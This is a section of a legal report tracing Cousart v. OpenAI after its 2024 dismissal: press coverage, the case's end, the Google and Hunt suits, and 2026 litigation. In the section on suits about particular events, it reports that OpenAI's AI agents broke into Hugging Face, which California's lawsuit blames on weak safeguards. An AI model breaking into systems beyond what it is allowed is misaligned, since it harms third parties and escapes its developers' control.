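No published quotation from the order contains the word "catastrophe" or "extinction", though the nuclear comparison comes close. The National Law Review and the District of Hawaii both describe the case using the phrase "AI's risks to humanity", which suggests that the judge used that phrase or something like it. If so, he mentioned the largest risks, but probably only as an example of what the lawyers should have left out. The Hawaii court's summary that the plaintiffs' complaint was "about AI's risks to humanity" is imprecise, because their legal claims were about data.

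No quotation shows Judge Chhabria calling an allegation speculative. That word comes from *Hunt*, where the judge found the alleged future harms "simply too speculative" to give the plaintiff standing. Judge Chhabria addressed only whether the complaint was readable, not whether the alleged harms were likely enough to sue over.

The town hall sentence is about where people should take their concerns about AI. Without its first half, it can sound as if the judge thought the fears were silly. But the first half isn't a finding that AI is dangerous, because he had heard no evidence on that and his "may well" is tentative. The sentence would apply naturally to a request like the September complaint's "AI Council", which would have approved new uses of OpenAI's products, although no published account says he had the council in mind.

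### How the press presented the ruling

In the headline of Brittain's Reuters story, the companies defeated the suit "for now", and the story included both halves of the town hall sentence. Konnath's (2024) article for the legal news service Law360, *Microsoft, OpenAI Beat Overstuffed Privacy Suit, For Now*, included the same qualifier. The word "overstuffed" also sums up the judge's reasoning well.

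The other headlines were accurate but easier to misread. Hughes reported for MLex on the day of the ruling that OpenAI had got a "dismissal", without adding "for now". Someone who saw only the headline could have thought the case was over, though Hughes's opening sentence gave the right reason for the dismissal. Mealey's used the headline "Town Hall Fodder" and reported in its summary that the plaintiffs had raised policy concerns better suited to a town hall than a courtroom. That captures the judge's rebuke but makes his comment about the right place for such arguments sound more like a verdict on the whole case. The National Law Review placed the ruling in a wave of suits against AI companies that had mostly failed so far, but added that the law on training AI still had legitimate open questions.

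None of these headlines mentioned the danger of AI. A year earlier, the headline of Miller's story about the June suit had included "catastrophic risk."

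## What happened after the dismissal, and how have other courts used it?

The plaintiffs never filed the shorter complaint that Ryan Clarkson had promised, and *Cousart* ended without a ruling on any of their claims. At least two other judges have since cited Judge Chhabria's order. One relied on it to dismiss a similar suit against Google. The other cited it when dismissing a suit about the dangers of AI on a ground that Judge Chhabria had not considered.

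### How *Cousart* ended

The clearest account comes from Covington (2025), the law firm that defended Microsoft, which announced that the plaintiffs had "opted not to amend" after the order. The firm had reason to publicise its win, but little reason to invent a fact that anyone could check on the public docket. Law360, which had covered the case since the day after Morgan & Morgan filed it, lists no stories about it after 28 May 2024.

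The case may have been over by early July. Cooley's *Litigator of the Week* (2024) reported on 9 July that The American Lawyer had credited seven of the firm's lawyers with a win for OpenAI in a class action over privacy, property and the training of language models. Cooley doesn't name the case, but the description fits *Cousart*. The mention came six weeks after the order, perhaps because the plaintiffs had just let their deadline pass, or perhaps as late praise for the order itself.

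We can only guess why they gave up. Judge Chhabria had doubts about trusting these lawyers with a class, a serious problem for firms whose fees would normally depend on what the class recovered. The lawyers would also have had to answer Microsoft's argument that they had described other people's experiences, and shortening the complaint wouldn't have done that. They needed facts about their 13 clients, and OpenAI probably had the facts about scraping.

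A lawyer's profile on Inside Class Actions, Covington's blog, lists the case as a "landmark class action" that the firm "defeated". That describes the result fairly, but it could suggest that a court rejected the plaintiffs' legal theories. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, chose the case as one of its Top Verdicts of 2024, although the case never went to trial.

It is unclear whether the court closed the case with prejudice. Either way, the outcome doesn't bind the hundreds of millions of other people the plaintiffs hoped to represent, because no judge had certified a class.

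### The suit against Google

Clarkson had brought a parallel case, *J.L. v. Alphabet*, in the same court on 11 July 2023, two weeks after the June suit. According to Law360's *J. L. et al v. Alphabet Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs accused Google of "secretly stealing everything ever created and shared on the internet" to build its chatbot Bard, and of putting the world "at peril" for profit. Google's lawyers called the complaint an "anti-AI polemic". After the plaintiffs rewrote it in January 2024, Google argued that they had "only made things worse".

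Judge Chhabria issued the *Cousart* ruling on the Friday before a holiday weekend, and Google's lawyers sent it to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín the following Tuesday. She dismissed the complaint against Google on 6 June, without waiting for the hearing she had scheduled for September on Google's motion to dismiss (Konnath, 2024, *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*).

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 28 copyright suits v. AI (Jul. 14, 2024)* (2024), a blog's list of pending cases, reproduces the main passage of her order. She gave her reasons in one sentence, citing "the concerns expressed by Judge Chhabria" and the overlap between the two cases in plaintiffs, lawyers and claims. In that passage she didn't identify anything wrong with the Google complaint itself or mention AI risk.

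She therefore took very little law from *Cousart*. Her reasoning depended on much the same people having filed both suits, so it would do little to help a defendant facing different lawyers and a tidier complaint. Covington mentions in its announcement that another judge cited the decision when "dismissing similar claims against Google". That is accurate, but it makes the order sound more like a precedent on AI and privacy than it was.

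The shortcut was also slightly unfair to the Google plaintiffs. Judge Chhabria's objection to the copyright passages in *Cousart* didn't apply to their suit, which was partly about copyright. But Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed their complaint without prejudice and gave them 21 days to file another, so any unfairness did little harm.

This time the lawyers did amend, filing a new complaint on 26 June. The docket entry names only one plaintiff, the author Jill Leovy. By December the court had combined the case with a suit by visual artists. *In Re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2024), the combined complaint, has 43 numbered pages and two counts, both for copyright infringement. It has no privacy claim, and its table of contents lists no section on the dangers of AI. Some of the old language remains, including a heading about an "arms race" and an accusation of "years-long theft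 of data". Clarkson was one of several firms that signed the complaint, so the other lawyers may have done as much to shorten it as Judge Chhabria's rebuke did.

The ten plaintiffs could also make much more specific allegations than the people who sued OpenAI. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen alleged that at least five of her works were in the public image dataset LAION-400M. The author Steve Almond listed pirate sites that carried six of his books and alleged that Google had trained on data from those sites.

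In September 2025 the judge in the combined case let part of it proceed. *Google Gets IP Claims Against Some AI Products Tossed* (Atkins, 2025) reported that she dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, and limited the claims to six of 16 AI products. Clarkson's clients finally had a ruling on the substance of a complaint about AI training, but the case no longer included privacy claims.

### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

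In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt sued to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. Hunt, a public policy lawyer, represented himself. He had worked on AI policy for several years and had tried unsuccessfully to get safety legislation introduced in the state.

Judge Jill Otake of the District of Hawaii dismissed Hunt's suit on 17 September 2025 for lack of standing, because he had not shown a concrete personal injury that an order against OpenAI would remedy. She explained that a federal court cannot hear claims from a plaintiff without standing, however serious their subject. Because Hunt wanted an injunction against future harm, the harm had to be "certainly impending", a phrase she took from the Supreme Court.

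#### Too speculative

Hunt had alleged that advanced AI threatened professional jobs, tourism, the Hawaiian language, infrastructure and democratic processes. Judge Otake emphasized that Hunt had hedged these allegations, saying that jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that they had the "potential" to worsen inequality. She found that these harms depended on a long chain of possibilities.

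This test is awkward for anyone who wants to sue over a risk, because a careful, honest forecast uses words like "could" and "may", which weaken the case for standing. Hunt couldn't have solved the problem by removing those words, though, because Judge Otake also found that he had offered little more than bare conclusions.

#### Too general

Judge Otake also found the alleged harms too "general or amorphous" to be concrete. Hunt had not shown how they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He replied that his expertise and years of advocacy gave him a personal stake, and cited decisions of the Hawaii Supreme Court. She answered that federal courts apply a stricter rule than Hawaii courts do. In one of the cases she cited, the court had rejected a plaintiff's "computer expertise" as a basis for standing.

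The comparison with other residents is the most debatable part of her reasoning. The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete injury can support standing even when many people share it. If an AI system killed everyone in Hawaii, Hunt's own death would be a personal injury by any ordinary standard. The stronger objection to his standing is that he hadn't shown that any such harm was imminent.

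#### No remedy in an order against one company

OpenAI argued that banning its products from Hawaii would leave its competitors free to operate there. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market, and that a court could act against a major contributor to a problem even if others remained. He relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, even though it was unclear how much regulation would reduce global warming.

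Judge Otake agreed with OpenAI. She distinguished *Massachusetts* because Congress had authorised that type of challenge, whereas no statute gave Hunt a similar right. His request was also weak because OpenAI could have kept building the same models in California. A ban in Hawaii would therefore have done very little about the most catastrophic risks, even if it had covered every competitor.

She did not find that AI was safe. She observed that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that its use carries certain risks.

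#### How the court used *Cousart*

Judge Otake cited *Cousart* at the end of her discussion of personal injury. After writing that Hunt raised only general moral and policy concerns, she cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision on standing, then added *Cousart* with "see also", which lawyers use for additional support. She described it as the dismissal of a complaint "about AI's risks to humanity" and quoted the town hall sentence.

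Judge Chhabria dismissed *Cousart*, a privacy suit, because of how the complaint was drafted, and he did not rule on standing. It is therefore weak authority for the point the judge in Hunt's case was making. Both judges did think the plaintiffs were asking a court to deal with questions of public policy. But Judge Chhabria's solution was for the lawyers to cut the policy passages and keep their legal claims. Hunt could not have done the same, because his whole case was about the danger.

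The citation did not change the result, because the Supreme Court's decisions on standing supported it anyway. Its main effect is on how people understand *Cousart*. Someone who knew that case only from Judge Otake's description would think a court had already dismissed a suit about AI and human survival.

#### What was left of the case

Judge Otake permanently dismissed one of Hunt's five claims, which relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine. That doctrine requires the state to protect natural resources and doesn't apply to private companies. She allowed Hunt to amend the other four claims by 8 October 2025 because he could "conceivably" allege an actual or imminent injury. Because Hunt is a lawyer, he would not get the leniency that judges usually show people who represent themselves, and she warned that she might not let him amend again if he still failed to show standing. She also declined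 to decide OpenAI's "political question" argument. It is unclear whether Hunt filed a new complaint.

### Suits about particular events

Plaintiffs who sue over harm that has already happened avoid much of Hunt's difficulty. Law360's case page *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) follows a suit in the Northern District of California in which a man's estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to murder his mother and kill himself. OpenAI can dispute what caused the deaths, but the deaths themselves are not speculative. In April 2026 a judge let the suit proceed alongside a separate state-court case by the mother's estate, without deciding whether OpenAI was responsible.

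California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is closer in subject to the risk allegations in *Cousart*. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

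The state has several advantages over Hunt. The break-in happened, it had an identifiable victim, and OpenAI's own systems carried it out, so an order against OpenAI alone could do some good. The company's past warnings about its technology would also be far more relevant than in *Cousart*. Its executives' statements about dangerous behaviour would be evidence if the question is whether OpenAI should have foreseen that its agents would misbehave.

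California still has to show that OpenAI broke the law, and one break-in may not prove a general danger to the public. In *Cousart*, the court ruled on the motions to dismiss more than eight months after the first complaint, so the first important decision in California's case may not come until well into 2027.

Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, which reached a jury in 2026, did not test whether AI is dangerous, although Musk has warned about AI for years. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his claims concerned OpenAI's obligations as a charity. Dechert (2026), which defended Microsoft in the case, reported that after a three-week trial the jurors found he had waited too long to sue.

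### Privacy claims in 2026

Courts have since considered privacy questions like those in *Cousart*, with mixed results. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, found that many early rulings on wiretap claims against generative AI tools had favoured the plaintiffs. Those suits often accuse an AI vendor of secretly intercepting and transcribing phone calls, so the plaintiffs can identify a conversation they were part of. Two Google users did worse with a broader claim that the company had let its AI tools track their communications without consent. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reported that Judge Noel Wise dismissed their suit in July because they had not shown that Gemini had harmed them. Microsoft made a similar argument in *Cousart*. The judge apparently let the users amend their complaint, according to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against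 Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026), which seems to describe the same ruling. A suit over OpenAI's own handling of data ended without a decision. Jon Woodard sued after a security breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, affected data about OpenAI's business customers and some ChatGPT users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reported that he withdrew the case in May but kept the right to file it again.
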